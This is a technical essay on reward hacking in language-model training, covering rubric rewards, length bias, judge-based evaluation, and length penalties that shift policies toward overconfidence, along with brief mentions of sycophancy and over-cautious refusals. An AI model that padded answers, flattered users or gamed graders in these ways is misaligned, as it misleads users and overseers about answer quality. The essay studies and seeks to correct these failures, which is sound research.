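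In science, stopping near the peak would have scored 67.5, against 57.4 for dropout. That is a wide margin, even allowing for some luck in picking the highest point of a noisy curve. But finding the peak required a judge that cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that takes less compute, the *self-internalisation gap*, which needs no judge. The policy first writes ten answers to a prompt with the rubric in its context. The same policy then computes the average log-probability per token of those answers, once with the rubric and once without it. The gap is the average without the rubric minus the average with it, so averages of −0.8 and −0.5 give a gap of −0.3. A gap near zero means that, without the rubric, the policy already tends to write the answers it would write with it.

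This works because the policy can follow a rubric well when it sees one. Even the base policy earned a panel score of 0.75 in medicine with the rubric in view, about twice the best score that any medical checkpoint trained under the weak judge reached without it. The rubric-guided answers stayed good throughout training, so they made a steady target. Under the weak judge, the gap narrowed until the middle of training and then stalled or widened, while the panel's score rose and then stalled or fell. The signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in all four main runs. Across three policy sizes in medicine, stopping at the signal's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward.

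The savings are small, but the signal takes little compute. But it can't be used to detect flaws in the rubric, because it measures how closely the policy's answers resemble answers written to satisfy that rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, which would have looked like steady progress.

### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the final medical policy of the strong-judge run with the base policy's answers on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the tuned policy on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubric, but preferred the base policy on 78.4% when judging without it. The models also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several features.

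| Rating without the rubric | Base policy | Tuned policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A stronger training judge reduced the loss of overall quality but did not eliminate it. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points under the weak judge and 0.31 under the strong one. Even in science under the strong judge, where quality fell least, the tuned policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the base policy.

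The panel's instructions probably made the result look more one-sided. They told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also counts errors instead of measuring their share. One or two wrong claims earn a 5, and three or four earn a 3. The tuned policy's answers were nearly three times as long, so they could lose points even if each claim was as reliable as before. When checkpoints were compared on the same prompts, answers that met more inclusion criteria contained more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false did not rise (−0.01). A patient may still be worse off with four false claims among forty than with two among twenty, even though the error rate is the same.

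The team attributes this to the rubrics' emphasis on what to include. *Inclusion criteria*, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight, while *avoidance criteria*, which require an answer to be free of errors or other faults, carried 8.6%. Rubric writers can list the facts that belong in an answer far more easily than all the ways it can mislead or ramble. Because those penalties are missing, conciseness and relevance are in much the same position as the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

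Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. That decline came from criteria that ruled something out, which fell by 6.3 points, while criteria that required correctness rose by 2.9. Within the two groups, criteria with more weight did not necessarily improve more. Safety disclaimers rose by 34.9 points with 8.4% of the weight, while specific factual claims rose by only 12.5 points with 49.4%. A line advising the reader to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer, but a specific claim has to be the right one for the question.

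This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't train a policy on rubrics with more weight on avoidance, and they ran each configuration only once. They also repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts, where overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. They linked the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which put 22.5% of the weight on avoidance. The balance of the rubrics can't explain the smaller fall in quality, because the policy had trained on the original rubrics and the judges who rated quality saw no rubric. A difference between the prompts is a more likely explanation.

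### Missing criteria or simple addition?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger reversal and offered a different explanation. The team trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics from the same collection and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case.

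The team blames the use of a weighted sum. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and one is to send the patient to hospital. An answer that meets only the other nine still scores 0.9, even though those nine are easy advice and it omits the one decision that matters. The team proposes ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into two to five groups before training and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the hospital criterion is in a group of four, the same answer loses credit for all four and scores 0.6.

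Grouping also changes how much each improvement raises the reward. Under the sum, raising the probability of meeting one of the ten criteria from 0 to 1 adds 0.1 to the expected reward. In a group of four, the same change adds 0.4 times the probability that the response meets the other three. Assuming independence, that is 0.05 if it meets each of them half the time and 0.29 if it meets each 90% of the time. Adding a fact therefore raises the reward only a little unless the response is already likely to meet the rest of the group. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a *failure clause*, which specifies something that voids the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

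The team compared this with several other changes to the reward. Every row except the untrained base policy is an average over three training runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, one added criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
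| Original wording, all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Original wording, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, one added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty β = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty β = 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the way the reward combines criteria matters. Asking the judge to read the whole list and give one overall score worked as well as ProRubric, and so did a version of ProRubric with partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring may not be the important part. None of these rewards is a sum of separate scores for each criterion.

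Criteria missing from the rubric also matter. The added criterion covers whether an answer addresses what the user asked, stays in scope and suits the person asking. Adding it to the ordinary weighted sum recovered 8.2 points of appropriateness, nearly as much as the 8.9 from grouping, and the two remedies together recovered 17.1. The team left this criterion out of ProRubric because it measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, which makes it a less independent test. Even so, the result supports both Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation and the team's own, which are compatible. A weighted sum lets an answer make up for a missed decision by including easy items, and a missing criterion lets the policy add irrelevant material without penalty.

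The experiment doesn't settle the role of length. The team concludes that verbosity isn't the cause, because answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. But those answers were still more than twice as long as the base policy's, and the only tuned policies in the table with appropriateness above 45 wrote fewer than 5,000 characters. The team also says a KL penalty restores appropriateness only by stopping learning, which is roughly true of the weighted sum. But with ProRubric and β = 0.01, the policy kept nearly half of ProRubric's gain in coverage and lost only 6 points of appropriateness, which looks like the best compromise among these reinforcement learning runs.

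Training the base policy to imitate RubricHub's example answers, each the best of six by rubric score, did better still, raising appropriateness to 66.3 and HealthBench coverage to about 35. The same rubrics were evidently good enough to pick out helpful answers, and the harm came from optimising against them much harder. Imitation did lower the policy's scores on a medical exam and a graduate-level science benchmark by about 5 points each, though it used one model for all subjects while the reinforcement learning runs trained a separate policy for each.

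Editing the base policy's answers to 300 medical prompts revealed some of the problem before training. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Recommending a needless, risky test changed the reward by only 0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Both changes were smaller than the 1.1-point change from paraphrasing alone. Under ProRubric, naming an item raised the reward by 2.2 points and the needless test lowered it by 5.8, but deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 2.2. The reward therefore still does little to protect the main decision, which fits ProRubric's incomplete recovery.

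*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing criteria more systematically. One model tries to write an answer that earns full marks despite a serious defect, a separate judge confirms the defect, and another model revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as France's capital gives full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. After up to seven rounds, the repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics generated in one step and 74.0% for the best competing method. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

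When the damage appears depends on the reference score used to measure it. In a rerun of the weighted-sum experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. In the dropout experiment, the stronger judge's score was still rising at step 200. The two experiments used different models and prompts, but they also used different measures. The stronger judge applied rubrics, so extra coverage could raise its score and make the first 200 steps look like pure improvement, even if the answers were already becoming less suitable for the person asking.

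The damage also depends on the subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used four general criteria to compare subjects and found that weighted-sum training cut appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, whether tuning appeared to help or hurt depended on the judge. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the tuned policy in 262 of 300 comparisons and the base policy in 3, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the base policy in 151 and the tuned policy in 15. The tuned answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges differed on whether the extra material improved them.

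## When is a rising feature exploitation and when is it improvement?

A rise in a feature such as length is exploitation if it earns reward without making the answers better. If answers grow from 100 words to 200, they may have gained the exceptions a reader needs or may just say everything twice, and the length curve looks the same either way.

Researchers have four main tests for whether a rising feature is exploitation or improvement. They are listed below by how firmly they can tie a problem to one particular feature, weakest first. The tests answer different questions, so a clear result from one doesn't make the others unnecessary.

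### Comparing with a reference score

The simplest check is to see whether a reference score for the tuned policy's answers rises along with the proxy reward. (The exploitation rate in rubric training applies the same idea to single criteria.)

An overall quality score can't show whether added length made responses worse, even when the score rises. If better accuracy adds 5 points and padding takes away 2, the score still rises by 3 despite the harm from padding.

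The test also fails when the reference score has the same weakness as the reward. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used PPO to tune Llama 7B policies on a reward that measured only length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

With a target of 156 tokens, a 78-token answer earns 0.5 and a 156-token answer earns 1. Language models simulating human annotators then compared the tuned policy's answers with the starting policy's on three kinds of prompt: general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and assistant conversations (RLCD). The table shows win rates against the starting policy.

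| Prompts | Longest of 8 samples | PPO, length-only reward | PPO, learned preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 48% | 56% | 58% |
| Stack | 57% | 59% | 58% |
| RLCD | 52% | 64% | 63% |

By this measure, rewarding length alone worked about as well as a preference model. A bias towards long answers among the simulated annotators can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and still did better than the longest of eight samples, which averaged 141. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty made the difference. Repetitive text is improbable under the starting policy, so the penalty pushes the policy to lengthen its answers with description instead. When they removed the penalty on RLCD, answers grew from 98 tokens to 163 and the win rate fell from 64% to 51%. A reward with no information about quality may therefore have brought some real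 improvement, but we can't tell how much from the win rates.

### Comparing answers of equal length

A more specific test in the same paper measures how much of the reward gain remains among answers of similar length. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide. Within each group, they subtracted the starting policy's average reward from the tuned policy's, then averaged these differences, giving more weight to groups with more answers. The rest of the gain comes from the shift towards longer answers.

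Here is a small example with two groups and equal numbers of answers from each policy.

| Group | Starting policy: share of answers | Starting policy: average reward | Tuned policy: share of answers | Tuned policy: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 1.0 | 20% | 1.1 |
| Long | 20% | 2.0 | 80% | 2.2 |

Average reward rises from 1.20 to 1.98, a gain of 0.78. Reward rises by only 0.1 in one length group and 0.2 in the other. Half of all the answers, counting those from before and after optimisation together, are short and half are long, so the average gain at equal length is 0.15, or 19% of the total. The other 0.63 comes from a rise of 0.6 in the share of long answers, which score 1.05 more than short ones on average.

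These were the results for policies that the team tuned against ordinary preference models.

| Prompts | Average tokens, before and after | Share of gain left at equal length | Same, with a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 2% | 15% |
| Stack | 203 to 257 | 53% | 57% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 | 27% | 19% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because tuning more than doubled the length of the WebGPT answers, so few groups contained many answers from both policies. Singhal and colleagues therefore ran the version with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. Stack's high share can be explained by its answers starting near the length limit, which left them little room to grow.

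This result was important in 2023 and is still good evidence that PPO can gain most of its reward by lengthening answers, but it doesn't give a rate that applies to current models. The policies were small, and the WebGPT preference model predicted only 61.5% of human choices, where guessing would give 50%.

The method divides up the gain in reward, not the gain in quality. In the example, the 0.63 points from longer answers would be a real improvement if those answers contained more of what readers needed. Checking this requires applying the same calculation to a reference score. The 0.15 points at equal length could also come from flattery or some other exploited feature. The comparison at equal length can also suffer from selection bias, because the few short answers that remain after tuning may mostly belong to easy questions. Comparing them with the starting policy's short answers would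 then partly compare different questions. Matching answers by prompt avoids this.

A simple correlation between length and score is even easier to misread. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six model configurations answer 24 exam questions and then grade all the answers against rubrics. Among answers to the same question, longer ones usually scored higher, with a median rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge. Yet Claude Sonnet 5's answers scored almost the same on average as GPT-5.6 Luna's (0.875 against 0.868), despite being more than twice as long. Lin concluded that the judges rewarded rubric coverage, and that fuller coverage happened to take more words. Two model families are too few to settle this, because a bonus for length could have offset a real weakness in Sonnet's longer answers. Even if Lin is right, the covariance rule implies that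 selecting for high scores would still make answers longer.

Length explained much less of the improvement in a later experiment. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) compares Tülu 2 models before and after direct preference optimisation, a direct alignment method. GPT-4 judged the models' answers against its own ordinary answers, and then against GPT-4 answers of matching length. Tuning raised the win rate against ordinary answers by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Against answers of matching length, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, so between 68% and 84% of the improvement remained. These are shares of a judge's win rate and Singhal's are shares of the training reward, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

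### Editing one feature at a time

Answers matched on length can still differ in other ways, so an experimenter can instead take one answer, change its length, and see how the reward changes.

Language models can make such edits easily, but they tend to change other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the problem in *RATE* by adding typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. One began "It wsa great" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two scores would misleadingly suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

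The solution is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review again so that it began with a vowel, and it still scored −5.6. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero. As the team added more typos to the vowel reviews, the estimates from the original labels and from single rewrites got steadily worse, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

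The method gives unbiased estimates under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the edit, and their effect on the reward must add to the effect of the feature without interacting with it. Fixing typos meets the first assumption because the model does it in both directions. Changing length may violate it, since a model can add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one.

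Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models. They estimated a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested, so part of what people had called length bias came from other properties of the longer answers.

Length is also harder to isolate than an opening letter. An experimenter can turn a 40-word answer into a 120-word one by adding either new content or filler, so the result depends on which the instruction asks for. It can also depend on which answers the experimenter edits, because cutting a rambling answer may raise its reward while cutting a terse one may lower it.

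Fein and colleagues dealt with this by holding correctness fixed. They took correct solutions to school maths problems, averaging 171 words, and had a model expand them to 477 words. They then tested how often five reward models scored each version above an incorrect solution of ordinary length. An older model did no better than chance with the concise solutions but did well with the verbose ones. Several newer models had the opposite bias and more often scored a wrong answer above the correct one when the correct one was verbose. Developers had selected the training data for these models to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. A policy could exploit such a reward by becoming too brief, so a falling length curve needs the same scrutiny as a rising one. (The team used single rewrites, so some of the effect may come from other changes in style.)

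Edits show what a reward model responds to in answers that a researcher chose, but a policy may never write such answers, or may find a weakness that nobody thought to test. Lamparth and colleagues prove a related limit on removing a bias from a reward. Even if the true reward of every answer in a fixed set is known, no score computed on that set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the policy to another bias. Researchers therefore also need to measure quality and the other features on answers from the tuned policy.

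### Asking whether people wanted the change

A reward model that favours longer answers is wrong only if people don't want the extra length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore combined double rewrites with human judgement to test length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using 100 queries for each. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to exaggerate one feature, and then rewrote that version to reduce the feature again. Three people chose between the two rewritten versions, and the team compared the majority choice with the scores of four open reward models.

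| Exaggerated feature | Reward models favoured it | People favoured it | Reward models and people disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | At least 26% |
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | About 13% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Less often than people | About 50% | About 41% |

Reward models strongly favoured lists, but so did people, so the size of a preference says little about whether it is a fault. With length, people chose the longer version only a third of the time and the reward models chose it in a clear majority of cases. (The 26% in the last column is the gap between those two rates, which is the smallest disagreement that could produce them.)

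Overall rates can also understate disagreement. For jargon, the rates differ by about 27 points, but people and reward models chose differently on more than half of the pairs. So in more than a tenth of pairs, people must have chosen the jargon while the reward models favoured the plain version.

Three proprietary language models acting as judges favoured the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time. A researcher who used them as the reference score would probably mistake growing sycophancy for improvement.

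The human labels are noisy. For length, 89 pairs had a clear majority, but the published agreement rate implies that all three raters agreed on only about 14 of them. A single mismatch between a reward model and the majority therefore means little, though the overall preference for shorter versions is too strong to be chance. The authors labelled vagueness themselves because the questions needed expertise. In the structure test, the published instruction for removing structure is identical to the one in the sycophancy test, which asks GPT-4o to remove agreeable language. This may be a copying mistake in the appendix, but if the team used that instruction, the structure result is unreliable.

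People may not have objected to length itself. The instruction was to make each answer longer and "change \*nothing\* else", but in the paper's sample pair the longer version also adds a recommended amount of exercise and replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification". Readers could have rejected that version for its stiff prose.

People's preferences can also be mistaken. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators approved of more answers after tuning, although the answers were not correct more often. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports a similar problem with clinical advice, where the preferred responses were systematically longer and tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria. For advice like this, people's choices between two answers are a poor reference score unless they can check the answers.

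Researchers can instead measure what readers can do afterwards. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) tracked whether students showed understanding in the turn after a tutor's reply. Each extra 100 words was associated with about 20% lower odds of understanding, while concrete elaboration was associated with higher odds even after accounting for length. Confused students may have received longer replies, so this doesn't show that shorter ones would have helped. But the study measures something closer to the purpose of the answer and separates useful detail from word count.

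### Is a preference for length a bias?

Hu and colleagues reject the assumption behind most of the results so far, that a reward should ignore length. They argue that longer answers usually carry more information, which people want. They divide the quality of an answer into *desirability*, which covers properties such as correctness and consistency, and *information mass*, the amount of information it contains.

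Length alone did not win comparisons. When the same GPT-4 answer was pasted three times in a row, tripling the length without adding information, GPT-4 as a judge preferred the single copy more often than not. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost to ordinary ones. Asking for more detail did produce winning answers, and people agreed with the judge, as these win rates against GPT-4's ordinary answers show.

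| Instruction to GPT-4 | GPT-4 as judge | People | Length-controlled estimate | People, opponent of matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2% | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The length-controlled estimate is a standard statistical correction that removes the effect of length from the judge's win rate. It is meant to estimate the result at equal length, so it seems fairer to compare it with the last column, where the largest gap is 9.5 points. Hu and colleagues consider it unreliable because it differs from people's choices by up to 24 points.

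The table also suggests a compromise in the argument about bias, in which length accounts for much of people's preference but not all of it. For all three instructions, matching the lengths removed about half of the preference. For example, people favoured the detailed answers by 11.6 points over an even split, but by 6.0 points when the competing answer was equally long. The comparison doesn't show whether the half associated with length was a mistake. Hu and colleagues measure information mass with a form of entropy, a statistical measure of variety in the text, which doesn't measure whether the information is true or useful.

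Experts show the same pattern. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to different standards. The better work was usually longer. For 300 further comparisons, the team regenerated the weaker document to make it the longer one. Assuming that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, they estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' preference for better work was associated with length. Under that assumption, a share above half means that the lawyers leaned towards the weaker document when it was longer. The team doesn't call this a bias, since good legal work often must cover unusual cases. Regenerating the weaker document at greater length may also have improved it.

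Shortening answers can remove information that users need. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models given a stored note that the user liked short answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer fell from 478 words to 84. The share of decision-critical items it included fell from 88% to 70%, and the share of optional items from 45% to 23%. Most of the words were dispensable, but the short answers left out nearly a third of the critical items.

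The length people want also depends on the prompt. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was the feature most strongly associated with people's choices between answers to the same prompt, although the survey of their stated priorities had not asked about it. The association was stronger for long prompts and controversial topics. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old, where people tend to prefer longer answers, with a narrow question about what makes garlic spicy.

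Bu and colleagues tested two ways of making a reward model ignore length. Errors on "length-sensitive" comparisons rose from 19% to about 45%. A model that ignored length was almost bound to do worse on this group, because the comparisons were sorted by the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. The drop in overall accuracy, from 62% to 58–59%, is better evidence that length had been helping to predict what people wanted. A version that adjusted the influence of length to suit each prompt reached 63%. Even *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a correction for length, accepts that human preference may not be independent of length.

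A reward that favours longer answers is biased only if it gives more credit for length than the added content deserves on a given prompt. Establishing this requires comparing the reward with an independent judgement of the content.

### Reading the curves together

The table shows what a researcher can infer from a feature curve, the proxy reward and a reference score from the same run. These inferences depend on the reference score being sound and the changes being larger than the noise.

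| Feature | Proxy reward | Reference score | Permitted reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The answers are improving overall. The feature may be helping, or other gains may be hiding its cost. |
| Rises | Rises | Level or falls | The policy is overoptimising the reward. The feature is a suspect, and edits with human judgement can test whether it is responsible. |
| Falls | Rises | Rises | The answers are improving overall. The policy may have removed padding, or lost something useful while gaining more elsewhere. |
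| Falls | Rises | Level or falls | The policy is overoptimising the reward. It may be exploiting a bias against the feature, or another feature may have displaced it. |
| Level | Rises | Level or falls | The cause is probably another feature, unless opposite changes on different prompts cancel out. |
| Rises or falls | Level or falls | Rises | The answers are improving in a way that the reward does not register, so this is not reward hacking. |
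| Rises or falls | Level or falls | Level or falls | Optimisation is failing or has stalled. The policy has gained no reward, so this is not reward hacking either. |
| Rises or falls | Rises | Not measured | The curves cannot distinguish exploitation from improvement. |

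## What happens when a rising feature is penalised?

A developer who finds that a reward favours long answers can subtract a penalty for length and train again. The answers normally get shorter, but by the covariance rule, other features linked to length will change too. For example, if hedges such as "I'm not certain, but" make answers longer, a length penalty will make hedging rarer and the answers will sound more confident.

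### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues call it *reward bias substitution* when a correction removes one bias and shifts the policy towards another. To demonstrate it, they tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general chat prompts. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model, minus a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They trained four runs at each penalty strength.

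| Measure | Before tuning | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free answers) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error on TriviaQA | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
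| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Calibration error is the typical gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were correct. The chance that a correct answer carried higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% without the penalty to 65% with the strongest penalty. Sycophancy did not change significantly. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

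The damage is clear only at the strongest penalty. Even there, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. Sampling error on 1,000 questions can't explain an interval that wide, so the four runs must have differed a lot.

Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that reward models give higher scores to confident answers, and a length penalty removes the hedges that would have limited confidence. This is plausible but not established by the experiment. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the extra calibration error came from the model being wrong more often. The team measured confidence on trivia questions that asked for a probability. They didn't check whether the policy earned more reward by sounding confident on the chat prompts it was trained on, or whether it refused more questions. The experiment is good evidence that a length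 penalty can damage something nobody was targeting, but weaker evidence that the optimisation pressure moved to confidence.

In an earlier experiment, Miao and colleagues (2025) applied a length penalty of the same form to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but quality still declined late in training. The remaining problem was over-cautious refusals. They didn't compare these refusals with those of a policy trained without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused them.

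Length penalties might also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the author's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the post. But the dataset contains only one answer per model to each post, so it can't show whether a model's shorter answers to the same post are more likely to endorse the behaviour, which is the correlation that matters for training.

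### Sorting the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy tuned on the original reward with one tuned on the corrected reward. They look at the change in true quality and at untargeted features that should not affect quality.

| Change in true quality | Untargeted features stay the same | At least one untargeted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
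| No change | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

They classify the strongest length penalty as harmful bias substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as the measure of true quality and stated confidence as the untargeted feature. Another label covers corrections whose outcome depends on the dataset used to fit them. For instance, a length correction might succeed when fitted to human choices but fail when fitted to a language model's.

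Overcorrection can have two causes, and trying weaker corrections helps to tell them apart. If a half-strength correction improves on the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the feature was probably carrying useful information about quality, and the developer should leave it in the reward.

The classification counts a change in either direction. If a length penalty improved the answers and also made them less flattering, the result would be labelled a "contaminated" success, although most developers would welcome it. A report therefore needs to give the direction of each change along with the label.

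### Why a fixed test set can miss the damage

Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, such as a public benchmark. This check can't reliably distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with three standardised, normally distributed features, which could be length, stated confidence and accuracy. True quality is accuracy alone. The original reward is the sum of all three features, and the corrected reward leaves out length.

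In the fixed collection, the three features are uncorrelated. The proof then considers four base policies that differ only in how length correlates with the other two features. With β = 1, removing length from the reward changes each of the other features by minus its correlation with length. (In the third row, any small positive correlation with accuracy would do.)

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
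|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Each test on the fixed collection gives the same result in all four rows because the collection and the rewards are the same. The outcomes differ only because the base policies differ.

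Confidence falls in both rows where it changes, so the proof's example of substitution doesn't contain a growing bias. Changing the correlation between length and confidence from 0.5 to −0.5 fixes this, because confidence then rises by 0.5 and the rest of the argument still holds. This version also matches the proposed explanation of the experiment, in which shorter answers are more confident.

The theorem applies only when the fixed collection differs from what the base policy writes. If the collection consists of the base policy's own answers, a developer can estimate how tuning would change every feature by weighting each answer by e^(r/β). Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when the tuned policy favours answers the base policy rarely writes.

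Tests that only rank answers can also miss a change in the scale of the reward. Halving every score keeps the rankings the same but has the same effect on the ideal policy as doubling β. Since most corrections change the spread of scores, a corrected reward may apply more or less optimisation pressure than the original at the same β.

A second theorem shows that measuring true quality and every untargeted feature on the two tuned policies' own answers is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because those measurements define the outcomes, so the theorem's value is practical. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, using best-of-n or a short training run, with two or more base policies. The result covers only the tracked features and requires a trustworthy reference score as a stand-in for true quality.

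Fixed tests are still useful for a first screening. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy outcomes was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO.

### Removing a bias inside the reward model

Someone has to choose the size of an ordinary length penalty. Fein and colleagues avoid this by editing the reward model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes a score. To find a direction associated with length, they average the final-layer activations for verbose correct solutions and subtract the average for concise correct ones. They scale the result to a vector p of length 1. When the reward model reads a new answer and produces activations h, they replace h with

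h − α(p·h)p,

where α = 1 removes the direction completely.

If the layer that turns activations into a reward is linear, with weights w, this edit subtracts α(w·p)(p·h) from the score. It then penalises p·h, a learned measure of length, in proportion to the weight w·p that the reward model already gave it. If the reward model penalises long answers, w·p is negative and the edit raises their scores. The same method can therefore correct both the older reward model that favoured verbose solutions and the newer ones that had come to penalise them.

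The edit worked well for length. On RewardBench2, a general benchmark not used to find the direction, the older model's correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, it rose slightly from 0.27 to 0.31, the desired change for a model that penalised verbosity too much.

Fein and colleagues corrected a bias against hedging in the same way. Before the edit, starting the correct answer with an expression of uncertainty lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. The edit reduced this effect in all five models. Afterwards, the models still tended to prefer a direct statement on questions they had ranked correctly, but preferred a hedge on questions they had ranked wrongly.

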